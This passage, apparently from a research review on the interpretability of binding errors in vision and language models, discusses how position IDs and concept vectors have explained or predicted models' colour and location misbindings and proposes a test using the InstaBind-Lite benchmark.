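None of these studies used a model's internals to discover a new kind of misbinding in images. Campbell and colleagues predicted from psychology that shared features would cause errors, and confirmed this mainly in proprietary models whose activations they could not examine. The work on position IDs and concept vectors then looked for the causes of known errors.

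Savietto and colleagues came closer to a new prediction in a task without misbinding, where models had to say which of several colours was most similar to another. The overlap between concept vectors predicted the models' confidence, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. It was no better overall at predicting which colour they would choose. Cui, Prakash and colleagues inferred from synthetic pictures that a stronger location code would correct misjudged positions in photographs, and it did. They predicted how to correct the model's errors, but not when it would make them.

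In a better example, from work on language models, Tang and colleagues used the removal mark they had found inside a model to design texts that should cause binding errors, and the model often made them. For an equivalent test with images, researchers would find two places in a picture whose position IDs are hard to distinguish, then predict that the model will give the object in one place the colour of the object in the other. *InstaBind-Lite* already records which object a wrong colour matches, so they could check such predictions one answer at a time.
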